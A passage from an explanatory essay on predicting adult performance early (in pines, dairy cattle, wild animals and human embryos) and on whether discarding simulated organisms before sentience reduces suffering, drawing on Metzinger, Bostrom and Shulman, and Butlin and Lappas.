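| 5 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.8 |

Lambeth and Dill put the best age for selecting trees at four to six years. Selection at that age is less accurate than at 16, but generations pass more than twice as fast. Wu, in *Study of Early Selection in Tree Breeding* (1998), notes that early selection also lets breeders plant smaller field trials, an advantage closer to the purpose of early evaluation.

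These figures are uncertain, partly because the oldest trees in the trials were 20, so the predictions for age 32 are extrapolations. The results also varied a lot between sites. The genetic correlation stayed close to 1 at every age in some trials but not in others, and Lambeth and Dill could not readily explain why. *Age trends of genetic parameters, early selection and family by site interactions* (2016), a study of Japanese larch, estimated that selecting the best 5 per cent of trees gave a genetic gain in timber volume of 40 per cent in one Chinese province and 7 per cent in another.

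Height is also unusually easy to predict, because a tree's height at 20 years includes the height it had reached at 5. *Cold hardiness increases with age in juvenile Rhododendron populations* (2014) reports that conifer trials have found strong correlations between height at 3 to 10 years and height at 20 to 25, but much weaker ones when the first measurement is at 1 to 3 years. This may be because newly planted seedlings are still adapting to their site.

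A young tree's size can also give breeders a better guide to its genes, and therefore to how its relatives will grow, than to its own later growth. In a 40-year trial of Korean pine, *Genetic parameter changes and age−age correlations in Pinus koraiensis growth* (2024) found that the earliest measurements of timber volume had a correlation of about 0.3 with volume at 40 years, but a genetic correlation above 0.6.

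A DNA test could let breeders select trees as seedlings. In 2012 Marcio Resende and colleagues tried this on about 800 loblolly pines and predicted height and diameter with accuracies of 0.63 to 0.75. But models fitted to very young trees did not predict the same traits well at age six, so breeders would still need data from older trees to build a model they could use on seedlings.

### Dairy cattle

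A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters. They had to wait about five years for the daughters to be born, grow up and produce milk. Genomic prediction replaces the wait with a calculation:

1. Breeders collect DNA and performance records from a large number of animals, called the reference population.
2. A statistical model estimates how much each of many thousands of DNA markers raises or lowers performance.
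3. For a new calf, a program adds up the effects of the markers it carries.

The calf needs no performance record of its own, and the same sum works for an embryo if a laboratory can read DNA from a few of its cells.

Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard proposed the method in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps* (2001), before anyone could afford to read as many markers as it needed, and tested it on a simulated genome. They had to estimate about 50,000 effects, too many for ordinary regression with the number of animals they had. When they kept only the largest effects, the accuracy was 0.32, because the model overestimated those effects. The accuracy rose to 0.73 with a method that assumed every stretch of the genome contributed equally to the variation, and to 0.85 with one that let some stretches contribute more than others.

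Accuracy here means the correlation between an animal's predicted and true genetic value. The predictive correlation, which compares the prediction with the animal's own performance, is lower because performance also depends on feed, illness and chance. The predictive correlation equals the accuracy multiplied by the square root of the heritability. With a heritability of 0.3, which is typical of milk yield, an accuracy of 0.85 gives a predictive correlation of 0.47.

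Real cattle soon gave similar results. In 2009 Paul VanRaden and colleagues used DNA to predict the genetic merit of young Holstein bulls, then compared the predictions with the performance of the bulls' daughters. Accuracy averaged about 0.71 across 27 traits, compared with 0.52 for forecasts based only on the bulls' parents. The DNA helped to distinguish full brothers, who receive identical forecasts when only their parents are considered. Accuracies for milk traits have since risen above 0.8 in the largest Holstein programmes.

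### How many adults a genetic score needs

These accuracies depend on the size of the reference population. In the simulated pigs of *Optimizing the Construction and Update Strategies for the Genomic Selection* (2022), accuracy rose almost in a straight line as the reference population grew. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, give an approximate formula for the predictive correlation r:

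r² = h² / (1 + M / (N × h²))

N is the number of individuals measured, h² is the heritability that the markers can capture, and M is roughly the number of stretches of the genome that vary independently. With a heritability of 0.5, the formula gives these predictive correlations:

| Adults measured | M = 54 | M = 1,000 | M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
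| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The first column matches the 54 numbers in Medvid and colleagues' genomes. The formula assumes that the effects of different parts of the genome add up, which is roughly true of milk yield but probably not of rules for growing a brain, so real figures for simulated organisms could be much worse.

Cattle have a fairly low M because most members of a modern dairy breed descend from a few bulls and share long stretches of DNA. Breeders can therefore get good predictions from a few thousand bulls, while human geneticists need hundreds of thousands of people. A simulated population bred from a few parents in each generation would also have a fairly low M.

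Dairy farmers measure their cows anyway, so the records add no burden for the cows. In a simulation, the experimenter creates every adult in the reference population partly to obtain its record. Still, if the score stays accurate, 1,000 such adults would be only 0.5 per cent of the 200,000 that a run of 200 generations creates without early evaluation.

Genomic prediction may not stay accurate for long. *Long-term response to genomic selection* (2012) simulated ten generations of selection. Accuracy was 0.63 within the reference population, but it dropped steeply in the first generations and was between 0.07 and 0.16 by the tenth. Accuracy has fallen less in real pigs. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* (2025) cites a study of commercial herds in which it fell by 19 per cent for growth and 41 per cent for fitness traits by the ninth generation. Another study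 it cites concluded that breeders must keep adding new animals to the reference population, although they may be able to drop some of the oldest.

Part of the decline happens because a marker usually only sits near the gene that matters, and recombination gradually separates the two. A simulation avoids this problem because the program can read the genome's working parts directly. However, selection also spreads the best-understood variants to the whole population. The remaining differences are then in parts of the genome on which the model has less data, and there are no records of new mutations. If an experimenter had to measure 1,000 new adults every five generations, a run of 200 generations would need 40,000 adults. That is a fifth of the number needed without early evaluation, not counting adults grown during the search itself.

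### Wild animals

Breeders choose traits they can predict, but evolution selects for lifetime reproductive success (the number of offspring an individual has in its life), which is much harder to predict.

Since 1985, ecologists have tagged and weighed most of the lambs born in a wild population of Soay sheep on the Scottish islands of St Kilda. *Sex-specific effects of early-life adversity on adult fitness in a wild mammal* (Drake, Ravindran and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,721 of these sheep that had survived their first year. Females that were one standard deviation heavier at birth had about 17 per cent more offspring, and males that were one standard deviation heavier had about 38 per cent more.

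These are differences between averages, and individual sheep vary far more. Females had between 0 and 20 offspring and males between 0 and 94. Judging by the scatter in the fitted model, the correlation between birth weight and lifetime success is perhaps 0.1 to 0.2. It would probably be higher if the analysis included lambs that died in their first year, because lighter lambs were more likely to die.

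Wet, stormy winters killed more lambs, but the males that survived them lived longer and had more offspring than males born in easier years. Drake and colleagues think the storms removed the weaker lambs. If so, the storms acted as a harsher early test that left better adults, as early evaluation is meant to do, but they did this by killing lambs that could presumably suffer.

Evidence from other species is similarly mixed. *Born with an advantage* (2024) found that female Columbian ground squirrels that were heavier at weaning lived longer, while those with heavier mothers had more offspring. *Reproductive senescence in a polymorphic raptor* (2026) found that good conditions early in life were associated with more fledglings in Eleonora's falcons, but only among birds that lived long enough to benefit.

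### How much is luck

Snyder and Ellner, in *Pluck or luck* (2018), calculated how much of the variation in lifetime reproductive success comes from differences between individuals. They split the variance into two parts, where R is an individual's number of offspring and x is its traits:

Var(R) = average of Var(R given x) + variance of the average R given x

The first part is luck, meaning the variation among individuals with identical traits, and the second is the effect of the traits. In kittiwakes, a kind of gull, traits explained 38.9 per cent of the variance, even though Snyder and Ellner assumed that the birds best at surviving were also the most likely to breed. A perfect measure of a kittiwake's quality would therefore correlate at 0.62 with its number of offspring.

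They expected a stronger effect in two plants from Idaho's sagebrush country, where seedlings crowded by large neighbours usually die. But crowding at birth and size at age two together explained less than 2 per cent of the variance, a correlation of at most 0.14. Most seedlings die wherever they sprout, and the survivors vary greatly in lifespan.

Lifespan varies widely even among individuals with the same chance of survival. If every adult bird has an 81 per cent chance of surviving each year, about one in five dies within a year and one in eight lives for at least another ten. *Lifetime reproductive output* (2017) gives an extreme example from a model of eastern hemlocks in which trees of the same size have the same prospects. The average tree has 1.4 offspring, but the standard deviation is 38, because nearly all die small and a few survive to reproduce for a very long time.

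*Quantifying the effect of genetic, environmental and individual demographic stochastic variability* (Steiner, Tuljapurkar and Roach, 2021) compared genes and chance more directly, using records from a field experiment on ribwort plantains from 16 known fathers. The plants were planted over several years and followed until they died.

| Source of variation | Lifespan | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
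| Father | 1% | 1% |
| Year | 25% | 5% |
| Different fathers' offspring doing well in different years | 7% | 6% |
| Chance | 68% | 88% |

The father supplies only half of a plant's genes, so some of the "chance" must be genetic. Under simple inheritance, the full genetic share would be about four times the father's, which is still only 4 per cent. Steiner and colleagues also point out that genetically identical animals differ a great deal in the laboratory. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the standard deviation of lifespan is about a quarter to a third of the average.

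Authier, Aubry and Cam (2017), in *Wolf in sheep's clothing*, argue that badly specified models undermine the tests used to show that luck is so dominant. In a model, unmeasured differences between individuals count as luck, even when they are real differences in health or skill. *From early life to senescence* (2017) found such differences in a long-lived seabird. Birds that did well at one stage of life tended to do well at the others, and those born in crowded years did worse throughout life. But Hernández, Ellner and colleagues (2024), in *The natural history of luck*, cite several studies in which luck outweighed measured traits, and others in which individuals within a clone differed more than the clones differed from each other.

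### Averaging out the luck

Luck interferes much more with predicting one organism's life than with predicting its genome's expected fitness, the average result if many organisms grew from that genome. Snyder and Ellner explain that natural selection still works because good and bad luck largely cancel out across many individuals with similar traits. Dairy breeders used the same principle when they judged a bull by his daughters' average performance.

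A simulation can do this more thoroughly by running the same genome many times. Suppose the genome explains a share H of the variation between single lives. The highest correlation that any genome score could have with the average of n lives is

√(H / (H + (1 − H) / n))

| Share explained by the genome | One life | Average of 10 lives | Average of 100 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
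| 10% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 39% | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A genome score may therefore predict expected fitness very well even if it correlates only weakly with the outcomes of single lives, because luck also affects each outcome.

Repeated runs of the same genome average out luck, but each run is another life, so growing 100 copies of every candidate would defeat the purpose of early evaluation. An experimenter limited to 1,000 adults for fitting the early score should usually grow 1,000 different genomes once each instead of ten genomes 100 times each. The statistical model then averages out luck across all the organisms that share a piece of genome, as it does for cattle.

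The experimenter can also reduce luck by giving every candidate the same world, with the same weather and the same food in the same places. This makes comparisons fairer without simulating more lives. But evolution could then produce organisms suited only to that world, so the world should change between generations.

### Human embryos

A couple using in vitro fertilisation typically has about five viable embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read an embryo's DNA from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, much as genomic prediction does for a calf.

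The expected gain follows from the breeders' formula with one change. Siblings' scores vary only about 0.71 times as much as those of unrelated people, because siblings share half of the variation:

gain = i × r × σ × 0.71

The best of five embryos scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the family mean, so i is 1.16. For height, Karavani and colleagues' score correlated at 0.49 with the adult trait, and the standard deviation is about 6 cm, which gives a gain of 2.4 cm. For IQ, the correlation was 0.21 and the standard deviation is 15 points, which gives a gain of 2.6 points. Karavani and colleagues obtained gains of about 2.5 cm and 2.5 points when they combined the DNA of real people into virtual embryos.

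The gain from selection grows slowly as the number of embryos increases. By one estimate, choosing from 1,000 embryos would achieve only 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten. That figure comes from a rough approximation. The exact ratio for a bell curve is about 2.1, which is still a small improvement for a hundred times as many embryos.

The team could not wait for embryos to grow up, so they tested the height score on 28 large families whose children were already adults. The highest-scoring child was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. Choosing at random among about ten children would have found the tallest in roughly three families, so the score was informative but far from reliable.

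Later work has both raised and lowered expectations. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports a much better score, which correlates at about 0.5 with general cognitive ability after correcting for errors in the tests. About 88 per cent of the effect remained in comparisons between siblings. With that score, the formula gives about 5 IQ points for the best of five embryos and 7 for the best of ten. The second figure slightly exceeds the upper limit of 6 points for ten embryos estimated in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on The Infinitesimal, a geneticist's blog.

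Sibling comparisons matter because a score can look accurate in the general population for the wrong reasons. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that some scores partly reflect a person's ancestry or the kind of home their parents provide, neither of which differs between embryos of one couple. For the same reason, an experimenter should test an early score for simulated organisms among siblings.

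*PEStimate* (2026), a tool for predicting the results of screening embryos for disease, accounts for the chance that the chosen embryo is never born and shows that earlier estimates of the benefit were too high. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) compared embryos chosen by breast-cancer risk score with embryos chosen by standard quality grading. Their score rankings typically differed by only 10 to 12 points, and the study does not recommend the scores for routine use in choosing embryos.

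Selecting for one trait can also cause unwanted changes in traits that are genetically correlated with it. Karavani and colleagues note that genetic variants associated with higher IQ also tend to raise the risk of autism and anorexia. Parents who choose an embryo will not know for decades how well the prediction worked, whereas a cattle breeder finds out within a few years.

### When early prediction works

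| Early measurement | What it predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pine's height at 5 | Genetic value for height at 32 | About 0.7 |
| Bull calf's DNA | Genetic value, average of 27 traits | About 0.7 in 2009 |
| Lamb's birth weight | Number of offspring in its lifetime | Perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Human embryo's DNA | Adult height | About 0.5 |
| Human embryo's DNA | Adult IQ | About 0.2 in 2019 |

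The figures for pines and bulls look better partly because they describe genetic value, which excludes luck, while those for lambs and embryos describe individual outcomes. Even so, prediction works best for strongly inherited traits in a stable environment, when breeders have records of many similar adults. In-ovo sexing is an extreme case because a chick's sex is fully inherited and the environment doesn't change it.

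A simulation could meet these conditions better than any farm. The experimenter can know every genome exactly and keep the world constant for as long as they like. The program can also store a complete record of every adult, so experimenters who later search for the same kind of organism can reuse the data instead of growing a new reference population.

Heritability is harder to guarantee. If organisms learn most of what they do from experience, two with the same genome may turn out very differently. An experimenter could make learning more uniform by giving all the young the same experiences, but might then miss organisms that would have done well with different ones.

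Open-ended evolution, in which simulations have no fixed goal and are meant to keep producing new kinds of organism, would violate the other two conditions. Each organism's environment consists largely of other organisms, which are also evolving. A body plan that succeeded 100 generations ago may fail once predators have adapted to it, so old records can be misleading.

New kinds of organism also have few similar adults on record. Carmi Lab reports that current scores for height and IQ work considerably worse in populations of non-European ancestry, even though all humans carry mostly the same genes. A simulated lineage that had evolved a new sense or a new type of neuron would differ far more from its reference population. The experimenter would have to grow many adults of each new kind before early scores were useful for it, and these organisms' capacity to suffer would be the least understood.

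## Does discarding candidates before sentience solve the moral problem?

Suppose an experimenter has an early score that works reasonably well. The moral case for using it rests on four claims:

1. Discarding a candidate can harm it only if it is sentient.
2. The rejected candidates are not yet sentient.
3. The early score keeps enough good candidates for the simulation to serve its purpose.
4. As a result, fewer organisms suffer.

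The fourth claim is the most likely to fail in practice, because it depends on how people use the computing time they save and on what the surviving organisms feel.

### Harm without sentience

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, defends the view that all and only sentient beings have moral standing. He adds that possible persons and unborn humans who are not yet conscious do not suffer. The same would be true of a simulated embryo that the program stops before the cut-off. Metzinger's view is popular because it is hard to say what a being could lose if nothing can feel good or bad to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, disagree with the view but observe that people on both sides of the debate about AI's moral status mostly take it for granted.

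One objection is that discarding an embryo deprives it of its future. *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?* argues that even a painless death harms an animal, because it takes away the good experiences the animal would have had. The philosopher Don Marquis used a similar argument against abortion in 1989. But a slaughtered animal already has a life that someone cuts short. If an embryo can lose a future before it can experience anything, then perhaps a genome can too, and few people would accept that the program wrongs every genome it never grows.

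Some philosophers think potential matters in itself. Bostrom and Shulman cite Shelly Kagan's view that a human baby has a higher moral status than it otherwise would because of what it can become. They add that potential has to mean more than technical possibility. If someone could turn a boulder into a superintelligence, that would not give every boulder moral status. An AI that only needs a safety limit removed to develop further has much more potential than one that needs far more computing power.

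This is awkward for early evaluation, because an embryo at the cut-off only needs the program to let it continue. Bostrom and Shulman also consider what would happen by default, and in a search that rejects 97 per cent of embryos, the default is rejection. But it would be strange if an experimenter could lower an embryo's moral status by planning to reject more embryos.

Kagan's example is a baby, who can already feel, so it does not show that potential gives moral status to something that feels nothing. An experimenter who is unsure whether it does could save the rejected genomes instead of deleting them. Ten million genomes of 54 numbers each, the length Medvid and colleagues used in their experiments, would fit on a memory stick. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that those systems could benefit later.

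Howells-Whitaker and Lazar base moral status on agency instead. They follow the political philosopher John Rawls in defining a person as anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life, and they argue that an AI could have both capacities without feeling anything. An embryo has neither, so their view permits discarding it. But an experimenter who checks only for sentience might grow a non-sentient person to maturity and then delete it.

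A simulated insect or fish is very unlikely to be a person in this sense. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that future AI systems will develop these capacities unless someone designs them to. But they mainly have systems built on language models in mind, and natural selection has produced both capacities at least once. Anyone trying to evolve human-like intelligence would also need a limit based on agency.

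### A small chance of sentience in very many embryos

No marker can prove that an embryo feels nothing. Simulated embryos might also evolve to become aware earlier if awareness helped them, as it may help some animals before they hatch. Animal Ethics' *The development of sentience in juvenile animals* reports evidence that some animals learn from stimuli before they hatch, and that skinks, a kind of lizard, can hatch within seconds when they detect a predator.

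Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, whom Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote, argue that we owe moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. One way to apply this is to multiply the chance of sentience by the amount of life at stake. Suppose that adults of some simulated species have a 20 per cent chance of being sentient and live for 10,000 time steps, while embryos have a 0.1 per cent chance and stop after 100 steps. A run with 200,000 candidates then looks like this:

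| | Number | Chance of sentience | Steps each | Expected sentient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, without early evaluation | 200,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 400 million |
| Adults, with early evaluation | 6,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 12 million |
| Rejected embryos | 194,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 19,400 |

Early evaluation reduces the expected total by 97 per cent, and the embryos hardly affect the result. Together they would matter as much as the adults only if the program rejected 120 million of them. Bostrom and Shulman would count copies separately, because they hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience.

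Embryos of the same design at the same stage are probably either nearly all sentient or nearly all not. So there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the program harms none of them and a 0.1 per cent chance that it harms about 194,000. The expected number of sentient embryos, 194, is therefore misleading.

The obvious objection is that such sums can justify almost any restriction. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that a spreadsheet feels something each time it recalculates, a trillion recalculations would produce a thousand expected experiences, and we might have to ban spreadsheets. The problem is worse because many theories of consciousness, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, literally imply that very simple systems are conscious to some degree.

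One reply is to ignore probabilities of sentience below some threshold, such as one in 10,000. The threshold would apply to each type of embryo, not to the batch, so scoring more embryos would not push the probability above it. But any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

These calculations are more useful for choosing between designs than for deciding what to forbid. The method that looks most cautious can be worse overall if it means growing more adults. For example, an experimenter with 10,000 genomes could score only the genomes, with a predictive correlation of 0.2, or grow them into embryos and score those, with a correlation of 0.5. By the earlier calculations, the best of 100 adults chosen by genome would be about as good as the best of ten chosen by embryo. Scoring embryos therefore avoids growing 90 adults,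 which removes 180,000 expected sentient steps and adds 1,000 among the embryos. It remains the better choice unless the embryos' chance of sentience exceeds 18 per cent, which is almost as high as the adults'.

### Simulations that need whole lives

Early evaluation suits a search for one capable organism, but a realistic simulation of nature needs some animals to die young, and some other studies need animals to live out their whole lives. In a simulation of sea turtles, for example, crabs and birds eat the hatchlings. If the program removed most of the turtles as embryos, the predators would starve and different turtles would survive. A study of ageing needs animals that grow old and decline, which may be the worst part of their lives. In a study of social behaviour, discarding a young animal's siblings would change how it develops, because they are its rivals and playmates. And a simulation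 meant to show what would have evolved on another planet can't select organisms by an early score, because the experimenter's predictions would then replace natural selection.

Fear is a difficult case. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, an online essay about wild animals, describes how prey in areas with predators stay anxious and vigilant even when no predator is near. A biologist would find it hard to study this without simulating animals that at least behave as if they were afraid.

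Simple stand-ins can sometimes help. The turtle hatchlings could be scripted objects with no nervous system that crawl towards the sea and provide food. For entertainment, Bostrom and Shulman would accept characters that only mimic suffering, but they think nobody should create digital minds that really suffer. They allow that some limited harm to digital animals might be justified if similar treatment of real animals would be acceptable. But they expect fewer such exceptions for digital minds, which can perhaps serve the same purposes without suffering.

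If stand-ins are not adequate, the experimenter is in much the same position as someone who experiments on animals. A study of ageing might need 500 old organisms. Scoring organisms early does not reduce that number, and the experimenter would have to show that 400 would not be enough.

### Spending the savings on more runs

Early evaluation reduces the computation each search needs, so people may run more searches. Similarly, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

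In the earlier example, where 3 per cent of candidates grow up and a score takes a hundredth of the computing needed to grow an adult, spending all the savings on more searches leaves 150,000 adults instead of 200,000. If people also spend more on computing than before, even that gain can disappear. The increase in computing that cancels it completely is

break-even increase = computing for one score / (computing for one adult × share of candidates grown)

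Here this is 0.01 / 0.03, or 33 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much computing a score takes:

| Computing per score, compared with growing an adult | Runs on the old budget | Adults in those runs | Increase in computing that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 7.7 | 46,000 | 333% |
| 1/100 | 25 | 150,000 | 33% |
| 1/1,000 | 32 | 194,000 | 3% |

If people spend all the savings on more runs, a cheaper early score gives less protection. An increase of 33 per cent is not large for the technology industry. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together almost tripled their spending on computing between 2024 and 2025. Growth counts against early evaluation only if it happens because searches have become cheaper.

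Early evaluation might lead to searches that would not otherwise happen. A university that could not afford to grow 200,000 adults might be able to afford 6,000, and an ethics board that would have refused the full run might approve the safer, smaller one. Each such project adds 6,000 lives that would not otherwise have existed.

The best reply is to limit the number of organisms that may grow up, however much computing is available. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, by Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, similarly suggests running fewer copies of a possibly conscious system for less total time. Under a limit of 6,000 adults, the experimenter could still use the computing saved to score more genomes, which improves the best adult without adding lives.

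The limit should also cover the total time the adults live, or an experimenter might make up for having fewer adults by keeping each one longer. A limit on each project achieves little if anyone can start another project, so a funder or regulator would have to set one limit for all the projects it oversees.

### Early death in wild animals

Biologists and economists have argued about whether a species suffers more if most of its young die. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng concluded that suffering should exceed enjoyment in nature. He gave a mathematical argument and an intuitive one, that most animals in many species die soon after birth and presumably have bad lives. Groff and Ng found an error in the mathematics in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019). The corrected model does not show whether suffering or enjoyment is greater.

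In the model, enjoyment rewards behaviour that leads to reproduction, and suffering punishes failure. Both use the animal's resources, and each extra unit produces less additional feeling. Natural selection maximises the contrast between success and failure with a fixed amount of resources. When n, the number of animals that fail to reproduce for every one that succeeds, is high, strong suffering uses up those resources quickly, so each failure comes to hurt less.

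Groff and Ng illustrate this by assuming that feeling grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Their equations then give

suffering of each animal that fails = ln(k × (n + 1) / 2n)

enjoyment of each animal that succeeds = ln(k × (n + 1) / 2)

The number k is larger for species that spend more on feelings. Here are the totals for 100 animals:

| Animals that fail, out of 100 | Suffering if k = 2 | Enjoyment if k = 2 | Suffering if k = 10 | Enjoyment if k = 10 |
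|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 35 | 115 | 115 |
| 90 | 9 | 23 | 154 | 39 |
| 99 | 1 | 5 | 160 | 6 |

So more early deaths can shift the balance in either direction. In a talk of the same title, Groff calls the logarithmic assumption very speculative and says the correction does not directly challenge Ng's intuitive argument.

*Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* argues against assuming that common injuries must hurt less. Adult mayflies live for only a day or two and gain little from protecting an injured leg, so they may feel little pain. Most baby sea turtles also die early, but the survivors may need their limbs for 50 to 80 years and benefit from learning to protect them. Turtles would gain no evolutionary advantage from starting to feel pain only after the dangerous first weeks. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* gives a more optimistic view of animals that die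 young, because predators probably kill very young animals quickly and even a short life can include some pleasure.

The disagreement is partly about values. Tomasik and Groff agreed, when Tomasik replied to Groff's online summary of the paper, that such models deserve little weight. But Tomasik holds that one animal's pleasure can never outweigh another's unbearable suffering, so for him suffering obviously dominates. Someone who gives happiness equal weight would have to ask whether early evaluation prevents good lives as well as bad ones.

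All of this concerns young animals that can already feel. If a raccoon eats a turtle egg before the embryo has a working brain, that death adds nothing to the suffering in the table, although it counts as an early death in any survey of turtles. We therefore can't infer much about suffering from the number of early deaths until we know how many happen after sentience begins.

Suppose that k is 10 and 99 of 100 animals fail, but 97 of them die before they can feel. That leaves three animals that can feel, two of which fail. If evolution adjusts to this, the model gives a total suffering of about 4 instead of 160, but each of the two failures hurts more, 2.0 instead of 1.6, because failure is now rarer among animals that can feel. Early evaluation would create the same pattern on purpose. The model is too speculative to rely on its exact figures, but it is a reason not to assume that the remaining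 organisms would each suffer only as much as before.

### What the survivors feel

A score taken before sentience cannot measure the pain an organism may feel as an adult, and the search may favour organisms that feel a lot of it. Edelman (2022), in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, warns that selection could produce a capacity for pain that no engineer designed. He cites evolutionary simulations in which a mixture of positive and negative states motivated agents better than positive states alone. These states need not involve any feeling, but if pain makes organisms learn faster, selecting fast learners could also select for pain. Metzinger fears that artificial suffering will become commercially attractive for the same reason.

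In the example run, early evaluation cuts the number of adults by 97 per cent. If each adult suffers ten times as much as before, total suffering falls by only 70 per cent, and if each suffers 33 times as much, it hardly falls at all. Each adult could suffer more, even if its pain were no stronger, because the program keeps it alive for longer. An organism that the program deletes after a one-minute test has much less time to suffer than one that it keeps for half an hour of further tests.

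The essay on cost-balancing arguments gives other reasons to worry about long-lived animals. Hunger has to stay unpleasant however often it occurs, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Chronic pain, such as arthritis in old age, can also persist under natural selection if the animal can still reproduce or has already done so. An animal in constant bliss, by contrast, would probably stop doing what it must to survive.

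An experimenter with only a few adults can at least treat them well, for example by feeding them and stopping a test when one is injured. The experimenter could also watch for signs of pain. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a virtual animal trained to avoid damage signals would protect its injured limbs and look for virtual painkillers. But if the program rejected every organism that behaved like this, it might breed organisms that suffer without showing it, much as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to hide their copying speed from his test.

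It might be better to change how the organisms are built. Metzinger lists four conditions that he considers necessary for suffering:

- The system is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- That model includes negative states, such as frustrated preferences.
- It experiences those states as simply real and cannot recognise them as representations that its own mind has produced.

If he is right, removing any one of these would prevent suffering. Edelman earlier worked on a proposal to remove the last one, so that an agent would respond to damage without identifying with its pain. In the 2022 chapter, he doubts that an agent could keep the benefits of pain without the suffering. Even if it could, an evolutionary search might restore the missing condition unless the program prevented it.

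### Compared with not running the simulation

A search with early evaluation is much better than one that grows every candidate, but it still creates 6,000 adults that may suffer, whereas not running it creates none. Metzinger proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that we cannot calculate the risk of creating suffering on a huge scale, because we have no good theory of consciousness or of what suffering would be in a machine. The damage could be irreversible, and he thinks it is unethical to take such a risk without knowing its size.

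Early evaluation would not exempt a search from this ban if the survivors were meant to have animal-like brains. Metzinger opposes deliberately creating even a rudimentary conscious self, so a single survivor could violate the ban. A search would be much easier to defend under his proposal if even the finished organisms stayed below the cut-off, but then early evaluation would not be needed to stop rejected candidates from developing mature minds.

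Metzinger wants research on artificial suffering to continue, and its results could end the ban before 2050 or extend it past that date. He admits that this research might itself lead to the first artificial suffering. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that his case for the ban rests on a category error.

Butlin and Lappas share many of Metzinger's concerns but reject the ban. Research could show developers how to build useful systems that are not conscious, and without it they might create conscious ones by accident. An AI design called Perceiver, for example, unintentionally included parts of a "global workspace", which one leading theory considers the basis of consciousness. Butlin and Lappas propose five principles instead. The right-hand column applies them to an evolutionary search:

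| Principle | What it would mean for the search |
|---|---|
| Give priority to research that helps prevent suffering and clarifies the risks and benefits of AI consciousness | Finding out when simulated nervous systems become sentient would qualify; breeding a better robot controller would not |
| Develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to such research and there are effective safeguards against suffering | Early evaluation could be one of the safeguards, but it would not supply the research purpose |
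| Proceed in phases, with safety rules and advice from outside experts | Start with very small nervous systems and review the results before allowing larger ones |
| Share knowledge, but keep dangerous details from irresponsible people | Publish the scoring method, but perhaps not the genomes of organisms that seem sentient |
| Communicate honestly about uncertainty | Do not advertise the search as free of suffering |

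The second principle is the strictest for early evaluation. A company that wanted to evolve conscious organisms as a product would violate it for now, even if it grew only a few, because Butlin and Lappas think we know too little about such systems to build them for other purposes. A search that nobody expected to produce sentience could go ahead, and early evaluation would guard against producing it by accident.

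If the organisms turned out to be conscious, Butlin and Lappas would generally want the organisation to pause the work. Pausing is easier in a simulation than in a laboratory, because the program can save every organism in its current state. The experimenter would then have to decide whether deleting the saved organisms would be like killing animals, and whether resuming them would be any better.
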